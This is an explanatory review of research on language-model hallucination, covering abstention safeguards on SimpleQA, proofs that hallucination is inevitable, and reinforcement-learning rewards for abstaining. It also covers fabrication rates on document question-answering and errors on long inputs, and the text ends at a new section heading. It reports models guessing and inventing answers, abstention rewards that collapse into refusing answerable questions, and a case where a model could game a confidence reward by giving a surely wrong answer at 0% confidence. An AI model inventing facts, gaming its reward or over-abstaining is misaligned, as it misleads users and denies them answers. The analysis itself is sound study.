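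A February 2026 test on SimpleQA compared Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with and without a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. The safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four models by between 3 and 13 percentage points, with Grok 4 dropping from 49% to 36%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected it. When each wrong answer lost a point, the same safeguard raised every model's score, and Grok 4's average went from 0.02 to 0.21 points per question.

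Stating the penalty helped even without the safeguard. With a one-point penalty, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question included the penalty. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard had negative scores, so each would have done better by abstaining every time. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Better scoring rules would expose this overconfidence, but developers would still have to train models to correct it.

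The same study tested GPT-5-mini with and without an instruction to guess. Asked the questions with no mention of scoring, it got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the remaining 63.2%. When told to make its best guess every time, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. The instruction added almost 62 answers per 100 questions but only about 6 right ones. The additional answers were right about 9% of the time, compared with 43% for the answers it gave without the instruction, so it had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. Accuracy alone had made it look worse than o4-mini, which got 20.6% right without special instructions and 20.2% when told to guess.

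People don't attach a scoring rule to their questions, a limitation that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model that abstains sensibly when the prompt states the penalty for an error might still guess freely when a user just asks for a date.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no amount of training could eliminate hallucination, and they offer a proof. They treat a language model as a computable function, a procedure that a program can carry out to turn any string of text into another. They assume a "ground truth" function that assigns exactly one correct output to every input. They say a model hallucinates if, however much training it has had, its output differs from the correct one for at least one input.

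The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. All the models, at every stage of their training, can be listed as model 0, model 1, model 2 and so on, and all possible inputs can be listed in the same way. The truth can then be defined so that the correct output for input 0 differs from what model 0 returns, the correct output for input 1 differs from what model 1 returns, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong on at least one input.

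With a small change, the method makes every model wrong on infinitely many inputs. The correct output for input 5 is defined to differ from the outputs of models 0 to 5, the one for input 6 from those of models 0 to 6, and so on, so model 5 is wrong on input 5 and every later input. The method requires a list of models that a program could generate. Xu and colleagues note that existing language models belong to such a list because they all finish their computations within a bounded time. The result also covers any single computable model, whatever its design or training data, because one model can be a list by itself.

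The proof is valid, but it shows only that no model can match every conceivable truth. It relies on a truth constructed to contradict the models, and gives no reason to think that questions about birthdays or leases behave that way. A model can also be wrong on infinitely many inputs without being wrong often. If it failed on every input longer than a billion words, it would fail infinitely many times without any user noticing. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) first strengthens the theorem, showing that every model fails on infinitely many inputs even when judged against one fixed set of acceptable answers. It then argues that the probability of meeting such an input can still be made very small.

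A second problem is that the framework of Xu and colleagues counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the question has an answer, because the model has failed to return the correct output. Most people who worry about hallucination use the word to mean asserting something false, which this reply doesn't do. The stronger theorem also restricts abstention. It allows several acceptable replies to an input, but "I don't know" can't be acceptable for every input, because a program that always gave that reply would then be a counterexample.

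"Why Language Models Hallucinate", a 2025 paper from OpenAI, answers the claim that hallucination is inevitable by describing a simple program that never hallucinates. The program uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or add 3 and 8, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. The paper concludes that hallucination is inevitable only for calibrated base models. Its lower bound on errors implies that a language model that makes no errors must have a large *δ*, the paper's measure of miscalibration, and training after the base stage can make *δ* large.

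This disproves the claim that every language model must hallucinate, at least if abstaining is allowed, but it doesn't show that a general-purpose assistant can avoid hallucinating. The database program abstains when a question isn't on its list. A chatbot has no such list, so it must estimate from the question itself whether its answer is likely to be right. The 2025 paper also cites work showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. So a developer can always reduce false statements by making the model abstain more often, and the practical question is how many correct answers are lost as a result.

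### Training models to abstain

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell from 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview to 50% for its successor. The newer model's accuracy was 53%, which Artificial Analysis calls comparable to the older one's. If both were at 53%, wrong answers fell from about 41 per 100 questions to about 24. Another set of Artificial Analysis leaderboard figures puts accuracy at 56% for the older model and 55% for the newer, so the newer model gave at most about one fewer correct answer per 100 questions.

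That comparison shows how much a developer can change between versions, but the published scores don't show how Google did it. Academic experiments are more informative about methods, and most use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions and training makes the better-scoring replies more likely. A common variant samples a group of replies to each question and compares each reply's score with the group's average.

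*TruthRL* (2025) compares two rewards within this variant. The first, which is the usual one, gives wrong answers and abstentions the same score. Training therefore never reinforces abstention, and it discourages both whenever another reply in the group is right. With this reward, abstention quickly fell to nearly zero. The second reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. In a group with one abstention and one wrong answer, the average is −0.5, so the abstention scores above average and becomes more likely. With this reward, the model continued to abstain at a meaningful rate. The experiment supports Kalai and colleagues' argument more directly than their survey of benchmarks does, because it used the scoring rules to train the model.

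The three-way reward can also make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) found that early in training, when a model is still poor at the task, many groups of replies contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and each such group pushes the model towards abstaining. Eventually all the replies in a group are abstentions and earn the same reward, which leaves no difference to learn from. The model then keeps abstaining, even on questions it could have learned to answer.

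*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains agents that search for information, using a reward for abstaining that depends on the question. The method estimates the model's chance *p* of answering correctly and sets the basic reward for abstaining at 1 − *p*. Answering therefore earns 0.8 on average and abstaining earns 0.2 when *p* is 80%, compared with 0.3 and 0.7 when *p* is 30%. The method lowers the reward for abstaining if the agent starts to abstain too much during training. *TIAR* (2026) also adapts to the difficulty of each question, so nobody has to set the level of risk by hand.

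Another approach is to remove the model's option to abstain. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), a theoretical study of the collapse, favours rewarding a model for a correct answer and for an accurate statement of its confidence. Damani and colleagues trained models in a similar way in 2025, using the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A model that is wrong after stating 90% confidence loses 0.81, while one that stated 10% loses 0.01. Because the model always attempts an answer, it keeps learning, and users can discard answers below a chosen confidence. The 2026 paper finds that the reward for being right must carry more weight than the reward for honest confidence. Otherwise a model facing a hard question could do best by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and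 stating 0% confidence in it.

The number of correct answers lost with these methods depends on the size of the reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining across several models and datasets, and found that it directly controlled the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. This fits the Gemini result, where wrong answers fell sharply with almost no loss of correct ones. It also fits the two-answer safeguard, which lowered accuracy by only 3 points for Claude Opus 4.5 but by as many as 13 for Grok 4. A model that can already distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones loses few correct answers by abstaining more.

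### Does reasoning training increase factual errors?

Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The worry that this training makes models less truthful is often based on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, both released in 2025. The clearer case is o4-mini, which gave wrong answers to 76.8% of the questions and abstained on 2.6% when Kalai and colleagues reran SimpleQA in February 2026.

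Training is a likely cause. Reasoning models learn largely from problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and the usual reward is one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. *TruthRL* shows that this reward discourages abstention, and *TIAR* likewise argues that it turns a model into a good test-taker that guesses rather than abstains.

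But OpenAI's next generation of reasoning models made fewer errors. GPT-5-mini was wrong on 20.8% of the same questions, and GPT-5-thinking made fewer incorrect claims than o3 in OpenAI's tests on ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI also states that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning. Reasoning training therefore doesn't have to produce a model that guesses. The reward used during training seems to matter more, but OpenAI changed much else between these models, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning training.

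Late-2026 results suggest the same thing. The four leading models compared on AA-Omniscience all reason before answering, yet their hallucination rates differ widely. More reasoning by the same model doesn't have a consistent effect either. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate rose at its higher reasoning setting, while Claude Fable 5.2's scores on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard barely changed. These settings apply to a model that is already trained, so they are only indirect evidence about the training. A direct test would train two copies of one base model on the same questions, one with reasoning and one without, and give both the same reward for abstaining.

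Reasoning helps most clearly when the model already has the information it needs to work out the answer. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes its letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out one letter at a time and correctly counted one D. If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, the model can't work it out by reasoning longer and has to abstain or search.

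## How often do models invent answers about documents they were given?

Many models invent answers about documents they were given, even though they can check whether the answer is there. In a test of 35 models from 2025 or earlier, using questions about things the documents didn't contain, the best model invented an answer to 1.19% of the questions and the median model to about 25%. Those rates are for document sets of about 32,000 tokens, or 24,000 English words. Only 11 of the models were also tested at 200,000 tokens, and the lowest rate among them was 10.25%.

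Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured how often models invent answers about documents they were given. The study included more than 4,000 test runs, which used about 172 billion tokens in total. All the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

### How the test works

Testing a model on real contracts requires someone to read them and write down the right answers, and a second model often grades the replies. Both steps can introduce mistakes. Roig's method, RIKER (Retrieval Intelligence and Knowledge Extraction Rating), avoids them by starting from the answers. A program fills a database with invented facts, such as who rents which property, at what price and until when, and records which optional clauses each lease lacks. It then generates the documents from the database without a language model, using templates that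 vary the tone, section order and standard wording. The database therefore holds the right answer to every question, including questions about things the documents omit.

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025), an earlier and smaller study, describes the documents as commercial leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. The same invented people appear in all three, so an agent who closes a lease may also appear in a field report and an evaluation. Each question specifies the form of the answer, for example only a number, and a program compares the reply with the database, so the same reply always gets the same score.

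The test has three main measures:

- **Grounding** is the share of right answers to questions that a single document can settle. Some answers are stated outright, such as the monthly rent. Others take a small step, such as working out the length of a lease from its start and end dates.
- **Fabrication** is the share of absent-fact probes that the model gets wrong. Some probes ask about a person or company that appears in no document, with a name from the same pool as the real ones. The right reply is "unknown". Others ask about something that a particular document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The baker's question about who pays for a broken window would be a probe of this second kind.
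- **Aggregation** is the share of right answers to questions that need several documents, such as how many leases a landlord has or what the rents add up to. Roig doesn't count errors here as hallucinations, because the model may have missed a document or made a mistake in the arithmetic.

Roig tested all 35 models at 32K tokens, 26 at 128K and 11 at 200K, leaving models out of the longer tests if they didn't natively support the length. The prompt contained the whole document set, so the models didn't have to search for documents. Roig ran each model at four temperature settings, which control how random the choice of each token is, and repeated every configuration eight times.

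The models ran on chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, and the choice of chip made little difference. Among seven models that ran on both NVIDIA and AMD chips at 32K, overall accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. The exception was DeepSeek V3.1, which fabricated on 14.38% of the probes on AMD machines, more than double the 6.35% on NVIDIA ones. Roig suspects that the AMD machines were running an older version of the software that serves the model, a difference users would not see.

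### Results at 32K tokens

Each rate in this part is the lowest a model reached at any temperature on any hardware. GLM 4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had the lowest rate at 1.19%, followed by the smaller GLM 4.5 Air at 3.37%. The only other models below 10% were MiniMax M2.1, DeepSeek V3.1, MiniMax M2, GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next 80B. The median was 25.79%, and IBM's Granite 4.0 H Tiny had the highest rate at 78.27%.

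Nearly all the rates at this length are whole multiples of 1/1,008, which suggests 126 probes asked eight times each. If so, GLM 4.5 invented an answer 12 times out of 1,008. Repeating a probe gives less new information than asking a different one, so the precision of these rates depends more on the number of distinct probes. With 126 distinct probes, a rate of 25% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

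These rates are shares of the probes, not of all answers, though the 2026 paper's own conclusion says that GLM 4.5 "fabricates 1.19% of answers". Probes are far more common in the test than they would be in ordinary use. The published scores imply that at 32K there were as many probes as single-document questions with an answer.

Suppose someone asks 100 questions about a set of documents, and the documents don't answer 5 of them. Qwen 2.5 Coder 14B, the model with the median fabrication rate, would invent an answer to about one of those 5. Its grounding score was 87%, so it would also fail on about 12 of the other 95, either answering incorrectly or wrongly saying the information was missing. About 1% of its replies would be fabricated, and misreading or overlooking what the documents contain would be the bigger problem.

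Absent-fact questions make up a larger share of the work for someone whose job is to find out what is missing. If a lawyer uses a model to check 200 leases for a clause that only ten of them contain, 190 of the checks are absent-fact questions. At a fabrication rate of 25%, the model would invent about 48 clauses.

A model's size did not reliably predict how often it fabricated. Among Meta's Llama 3.1 models, the 8-billion-parameter version fabricated on 39.98% of the probes, the 70-billion version on 49.50% and the 405-billion version on 26.51%. Roig concludes that resistance to fabrication comes mostly from training. The clearest support comes from two models of the same size. The original Qwen3 4B fabricated on 57.44% of the probes, and a later release, Qwen3 4B 2507, on 25.30%. DeepSeek's rate likewise fell from 26.49% for V3 to 6.35% for V3.1. Roig's conclusion also fits the experiments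 in which researchers changed how often a model abstained by changing its reward. Newer releases aren't always better, however, as GLM 4.7 fabricated on 16.27% of the probes, more than twice the rate of GLM 4.6.

### Finding facts and declining to invent them

A model can be good at finding answers in a document and still invent them when the document doesn't contain them. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air answered similar shares of the single-document questions correctly (90.18% and 91.47%). But Llama fabricated answers to about half of the probes, which asked for information that wasn't in the documents, compared with about one in thirty for GLM.

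| Model, at 32K tokens | Grounding (higher is better) | Fabrication (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.72% | 1.19% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 98.21% | 5.06% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.47% | 3.37% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.08% | 26.51% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.73% | 28.08% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.18% | 49.50% |

Many long-document tests include only questions whose answers are in the document. Llama 4 Maverick would score about as well as GLM 4.5 on such a test. A company that used it to choose between them would discover the difference only when someone asked about a clause that wasn't in the document.

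Across the 35 models at 32K, the correlation between grounding and fabrication is about −0.7, so models that find more facts do tend to invent fewer. This doesn't support Roig's description of the two abilities as "weakly correlated". Part of the correlation comes from a few very small models that were bad at both. Among the models with grounding scores above 90%, which are the ones people would choose from, fabrication still ranged from about 1% to 50%.

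### Longer inputs

The lowest rate of invented answers was 1.19% at 32K tokens, 3.19% at 128K and 10.25% at 200K. Some of this apparent rise arises because several of the best models weren't tested at 200K. GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate at 32K and 128K, but it doesn't support 200K tokens. The 200K figure is from Qwen3 Next 80B. Four of the other six models with rates below 10% at 32K weren't tested at 200K either.

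Comparing the same 11 models at all three lengths is fairer. The table gives each model's lowest fabrication rate, as a percentage of the probes.

| Model | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04 | 7.99 | 10.25 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04 | 13.75 | 69.53 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 12.20 | 16.88 | 27.52 |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27 | 10.42 | 46.73 |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.84 | 22.08 | 33.15 |
| Qwen3 235B FP8 | 23.31 | 21.81 | 32.94 |
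| Qwen3 4B 2507 | 25.30 | 29.79 | 26.02 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08 | 38.82 | 43.29 |
| Qwen3 30B | 36.11 | 35.07 | 41.04 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 40.18 | 43.82 | 47.21 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.44 | 52.22 | 52.09 |
| **Mean** | **23.6** | **26.6** | **39.1** |
| **Median** | **23.3** | **22.1** | **41.0** |

All 11 models had a higher rate at 200K than at 32K, although the difference for Qwen3 4B was less than a point. Most of the rise came after 128K. The mean rose 3 points and the median fell slightly as the input quadrupled from 32K to 128K. The mean then rose 12 points and the median 19 as the input grew by a little over half, to 200K.

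GLM 4.6 and GLM 4.7 account for about two thirds of that second jump in the mean. At 32K, GLM 4.6 invented answers at exactly the same rate as Qwen3 Next, but at 200K it did so on more than two thirds of the probes, compared with about a tenth for Qwen3 Next. GLM 4.7 rose from 10.42% to 46.73% over the same range. Without the two GLM models, the means rise steadily, from 26.3% to 29.8% to 34.8%. The list is also less varied than its length suggests, because seven of the 11 entries are Qwen models, and one of those is a compressed copy of another, with its parameters stored at lower precision (FP8).

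Twenty-six models have results at both 32K and 128K, and their mean rate rose only from 28.1% to 30.4%. The rate rose for 19 models and fell for seven: GLM 4.7, Qwen3 30B, the compressed Qwen3 235B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B, Granite 4.0 H Small and Granite 4.0 H Micro.

A lower fabrication rate didn't always mean a better model. Llama 3.2 1B's rate fell the most, from 47.35% to 28.33%, but at 128K it still answered only 29% of all questions correctly. Llama 3.1 8B and Granite 4.0 H Small each had a drop of about 8 points in fabrication rate but lost about 10 points of overall accuracy. A good result at one length also didn't guarantee a good result at the next. GLM 4.7 lost only 3 points of accuracy at 128K, the smallest drop of any model, but its fabrication rate then more than quadrupled at 200K.

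Several of the smaller changes are probably noise. Qwen3 235B had fabrication rates of 24.01% and 21.63% on two NVIDIA servers of the same type, with the same prompts and settings, so a 1-point fall for Qwen3 30B means little. With this many probes, chance could produce even Qwen3 Next's 3.2-point rise over the whole range, but it can't explain the GLM models' results at 200K.

Fabrication also explains little of the drop in overall accuracy at 128K, although the 2026 paper attributes much of the drop to it. Across the 26 models, accuracy fell by an average of 12.4 points, while fabrication rose by 2.3 points. Even if half of all the questions had been probes, the rise in fabrication would account for only about 1 of the 12 points. The rest came from questions that do have answers. Accuracy fell most on aggregation questions as inputs got longer. Qwen3 Coder 480B got 93% of these right at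 32K and 61% at 200K, while its grounding score fell from 93% to 82%.

In the 2025 study, the document set grew from 110 documents at 32K tokens to 369 at 128K and 637 at 200K, and each set had its own questions. Longer inputs contained more leases and more names, so there were more chances to confuse one tenant with another. The results show what happens when a user adds more documents of the same kind, as users often do, but we can't tell from them how much of the effect comes from the extra tokens and how much from the extra similar documents.

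### Temperature

At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable next token. Higher settings give less probable tokens a better chance. Companies that want factual answers often set the temperature to zero, and Roig tested whether this helps.

Across 90 combinations of model, input length and hardware, a temperature of zero gave the highest overall accuracy in 54 (60%) and the lowest fabrication rate in 42. In the other 48, a higher temperature (0.4, 0.7 or 1.0) gave the lowest fabrication rate. Roig concludes from this that higher temperatures reduce fabrication in a majority of cases.

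That conclusion compares a temperature of zero with the best of three other settings. If temperature had no effect, zero would come first in about a quarter of the combinations, or 22 or 23 of them, but it came first in 42. A user who has to pick one setting in advance can't know which of the other three will turn out best, so the counts give no good reason to move away from zero to avoid fabrication. The effects of temperature were also mostly small. The best and worst temperatures for a given model rarely differed by more than 3 points in overall accuracy, while the best and worst models at 32K were more than 70 points apart.

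A temperature of zero has a clearer drawback with long inputs, because the model sometimes repeats itself without finishing. Roig detected this by counting replies that hit the maximum length. At 128K tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did this on 14.05% of questions at a temperature of zero and 2.05% at a temperature of 1. For GLM 4.7 at 200K, the rates were 2.59% and 0.05%. This is probably because a model that always picks the most probable token keeps repeating a phrase once that phrase becomes the most probable continuation, while a little randomness can break the loop.

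Preventing endless replies doesn't necessarily make a model's answers more accurate. In the 2025 study, Roig raised GLM 4.6's temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 at 200K tokens. The number of endless replies fell from 184 to 4, but accuracy also fell, from 37% to 27%.

### The earlier study

The 2025 study tested 33 models, many of them the same, at a single temperature of 0.4. It supports some of the later findings and undermines others. GLM 4.6 collapsed in much the same way, with fabrication rates of 10.2%, 22.9% and 78.6% at the three lengths. Qwen3 Next again had the lowest rate at 200K, but it got there by a different route:

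| Qwen3 Next 80B | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 study | 40.9% | 9.6% | 15.2% |
| 2026 study, best setting | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |

The first row alone doesn't show that the model becomes more truthful with longer documents. Roig attributes the 40.9% to the small number of questions, which is very likely at least part of the explanation. The 32K test had 110 questions, about a tenth of them probes. The percentages are consistent with 11 probes asked eight times each, so a single probe could move the rate by 9 points.

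Roig also gave ten of the models a larger test with four sets of 150 probes, apparently on documents of the shortest length, since the inputs averaged about 27,500 tokens. Qwen3 Next's rate was 19.9%, about half the first figure of 40.9%, as one would expect if that figure was partly bad luck. But 19.9% is still nearly three times the 7.04% from 2026, and with 600 probes, luck is not a convincing explanation for the difference. The later study used new questions and reported the best of several settings, but the temperature effects it found were mostly too small to explain such a gap. The choice of questions seems to matter a good deal for some models. Qwen3 235B's rate varied from 11.2% to 18.5% between the four sets of probes, while GLM 4.5's stayed between 1.2% and 2.7%.

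The average effect of length is also weaker in the earlier data. For the 11 models that Roig tested at all three lengths in 2025, the mean fabrication rates work out at 34.9%, 33.1% and 40.4%. Without GLM 4.6, they are 37.4%, 34.1% and 36.5%, with no overall rise. Because the 32K figures come from so few probes, this is weak evidence against a general increase, and the 2026 study deserves more weight. In both studies, some models fail badly at 200K and others hardly change, so the average is a poor predictor for any one model.

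### How far the results apply

Roig, who works at Kamiwaza AI, is the sole author of both studies and notes that nobody has replicated the findings with a different method. Roig also discloses that generative AI drafted most of the text and produced all the tables from the raw data, and that humans reviewed the output. A few errors remain. For example, Roig writes in the 2026 paper that 17 of the 35 models fabricated on more than 25% of the probes at 32K, but the table shows 20. None of the errors changes the main results, which others could check if the raw replies are released as promised.

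The test is also limited by its documents, which are in English, come from templates and don't contradict each other. Real files have scanning errors, missing pages and amendments that nobody filed. Roig therefore treats success on the test as necessary but not sufficient for real work, because a model that can't extract facts from tidy documents will hardly manage with untidy ones. Fabrication rates on real files could well be higher for the same reason. The 2026 tables also give each model's rate at its best temperature, which most users wouldn't know. The difference is usually small, however. GLM 4.5's rate was 1.19% at its best temperature and 1.88% at the one with the highest overall accuracy.

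The largest gap is in the choice of models. The newest date from Christmas 2025, and they include no closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The four models compared on AA-Omniscience are all about a year newer, but their abstention rates on closed-book questions don't show how they would respond when asked about a clause that a lease doesn't contain. A model that often declines to answer from memory may still invent answers about a document, or the reverse.

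### Closed models and shorter documents

Two leaderboards test closed models on documents, though neither asks about facts missing from the documents. One belongs to Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations. Vectara gives each model more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens and asks for a summary of each that uses only information from the article. Vectara's own detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, excluding refusals.

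When Vectara launched the current version, shortly after Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, the lowest rate was 3.3%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for technical articles than for simple ones and generally rose with article length, even within this fairly short range.

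These figures look similar to the fabrication rates of the better open-weight models at 32K, but they measure something different. A summary contains many statements, and the task doesn't ask about information missing from the document. The instructions also forbid inference, so a model that adds correct background information violates them. The grader is also a model, and some of the differences between summaries could reflect what it happens to accept.

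Google's FACTS Grounding, the document-based part of *The FACTS Leaderboard*, has 1,719 examples (Google DeepMind, 2024), each with a request that a person wrote about a document of up to 32,000 tokens. The tasks include answering questions, summarizing and rewriting. Judge models first check whether a reply properly addresses the request, then whether the document fully supports it, and the reply must pass both checks (OECD, *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*).

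In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 74.2% of its replies passing, compared with 69.6% for GPT-5, 62.1% for Claude 4.5 Opus and 36.2% for OpenAI's o3. The 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies that failed may not all have contained hallucinations, since some may have failed for not answering the request. The replies were also long, and one unsupported sentence is enough to make a reply fail.

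In the same results, how well a model answered from memory was a poor guide to how well it handled documents. Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4% of the leaderboard's closed-book questions right, compared with 63.2% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it scored 69.0% on FACTS Grounding, about 5 points below the older model. Claude 4.5 Opus got only 30.6% of the closed-book questions right, compared with 58.6% for Grok 4, but it scored higher on documents, with 62.1% to Grok 4's 54.7%.

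## Do other tests also find more errors with longer inputs?

Other tests also find more errors with longer inputs. In most of the additional errors, models miss facts that are in the text, abstain on questions they could have answered, or draw wrong conclusions from several facts, rather than invent something. Fabrication rose sharply at 200,000 tokens in some of the models Roig tested, but it hardly rose with length in two other experiments from 2026. The newest models also cope with far longer inputs than the models of 2025 did. On one search test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% with inputs of 512,000 to 1 million tokens.

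Many long-context scores combine three abilities: finding a stated fact, reasoning over the facts, and recognising that a fact is missing. The table shows where each ability got worse with longer inputs and where it did not.

| Error | Clear rise with length | Little or no rise |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a stated fact | GPT-5-mini past about 100K tokens; Claude 4.5 Haiku by 128K; Claude Sonnet 5 by 256K; GPT-5.6 Sol past 512K | DeepSeek V3.2 up to 128K; Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-6 Astra up to 1M |
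| Reasoning wrongly | Claude 4.5 Haiku at 175K; GPT-5-mini at 272K; Claude Mythos 5 between 256K and 1M, on a task that also gets harder | DeepSeek V3.2 up to 128K; Gemini 2.5 Flash up to 1M |
| Fabricating | Several of Roig's open-weight models, mostly past 128K | GPT-5-mini up to 272K; Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash up to 512K; Gemini 2.5 Flash up to 1M |

### Finding a stated fact

In the usual test, called a needle in a haystack, a model must answer a question about one sentence placed in a long, unrelated text. This is easy when the question repeats the sentence's wording, and by 2025 leading models had near-perfect scores. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) made the task harder. Chroma has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs cause problems, because it sells retrieval software, which picks out relevant passages so that a model has less to read, but it published its code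 so that others could repeat the tests.

Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors. It kept each question the same and added only irrelevant text, so a longer input didn't also mean a harder question. Accuracy still fell as inputs grew, and it fell faster when the question was less similar to the planted sentence that contained the answer. Adding one sentence that resembled the answer but didn't answer the question also lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. For example, if the question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, the text might also contain a college professor's advice. These drops were larger in longer inputs.

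Chroma also asked models 306 questions about past chats, once with a full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. The models did much better with the short version. This comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of length itself, because models given the short version also didn't have to search for the relevant parts.

A year later, newer models could handle longer inputs before they started to miss facts. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models on an invented reference book, which a program filled with 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures. None of these could have been in the models' training data. Eliav cut the book to six lengths, from 2K to 512K tokens, and presented the same facts in four formats: plain text, Markdown (text with symbols that mark headings and bold type), prose and tables. Claude Sonnet 5 and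 Gemini 3.5 Flash were tested at every length, but Claude 4.5 Haiku and two open-weight Qwen models were tested only up to 128K.

At each length and in each format, Eliav asked 20 questions about stated facts (such as the name of the star in the Flasb system), 20 with a false premise, and 20 absent-fact probes. Each model answered every question three times. Eliav reports 30,480 scored responses, which must be a mistake, because the design allows at most 5,520 for each of the five models, or 27,600 in total. The reported number of absent-fact probes does match the design.

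Up to 64K, every model found 98% to 100% of the stated facts, whatever the format. At greater lengths the formats separated, as these percentages of correct answers show:

| Model and length | Markdown | Plain text | Prose | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 128K | 81.7 | 38.3 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256K | 95.0 | 85.0 | 96.7 | 93.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512K | 66.7 | 86.7 | 66.7 | 81.7 |
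| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 256K | 90.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 512K | 100.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 | 95.0 |

Each figure is based on 20 different questions, so one question is worth 5 points and the differences for Gemini mean little. Haiku's 38.3% is far too low to be due to chance. It also came from the shortest of the four inputs. The stated lengths are only labels, and at "128K" the book took up about 94,000 tokens as plain text and 128,000 as tables. The number of tokens therefore can't explain Haiku's result by itself. Plain text wasn't always a bad choice either, since it gave Sonnet 5 its best score at 512K.

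Each length had its own questions, so one unusually easy or hard question could be mistaken for an effect of length. Eliav also asked the models the same 20 questions at every length. On those questions, Gemini's apparent improvement from 90% to 100% in Markdown disappeared.

In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) instead used real prose, Honoré de Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*. They condensed it to ten lengths for each of four models, from 10% to 100% of the model's maximum input. They then inserted a paragraph of invented facts about the characters at one of ten positions and gave the model a 30-question quiz. Ten questions asked for stated facts, ten required an inference, and ten asked about things the text didn't mention. GPT-5-mini graded the answers, and a human who checked 60 of them agreed with the grade on 59.

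Gemini 2.5 Flash found 99% of the stated facts at 1 million tokens, and DeepSeek V3.2 found 99% at 128,000. The other two models did worse at full length. GPT-5-mini averaged 96.4% across all lengths but found only 89% at 272,000 tokens, with its score falling sharply after about 100,000. Claude 4.5 Haiku averaged 78.7% and found 68% at 175,000. The size of a model's context window is therefore a poor guide to how much of it the model can use well.

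OpenAI uses a harder search test, MRCR v2. A long conversation contains eight similar requests, such as eight for a poem on the same subject, and the model must return the reply to one of them, say the third. On inputs of 512,000 to 1 million tokens, CodingFleet, a website that compares models, gives scores from earlier in 2026 of 36.6% for GPT-5.4, 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 74.0% for GPT-5.5. The September announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives these scores:

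| Model | 256K–512K tokens | 512K–1M tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

The longer range nearly reaches the limit of Astra's context window, which is 1,050,000 tokens according to *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. Astra's score on this task barely fell with length, while Sol's still fell by almost 18 points. OpenAI reports each model's best score across all reasoning settings, so a user at a lower setting may see a larger drop.

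### Abstaining when the answer is there

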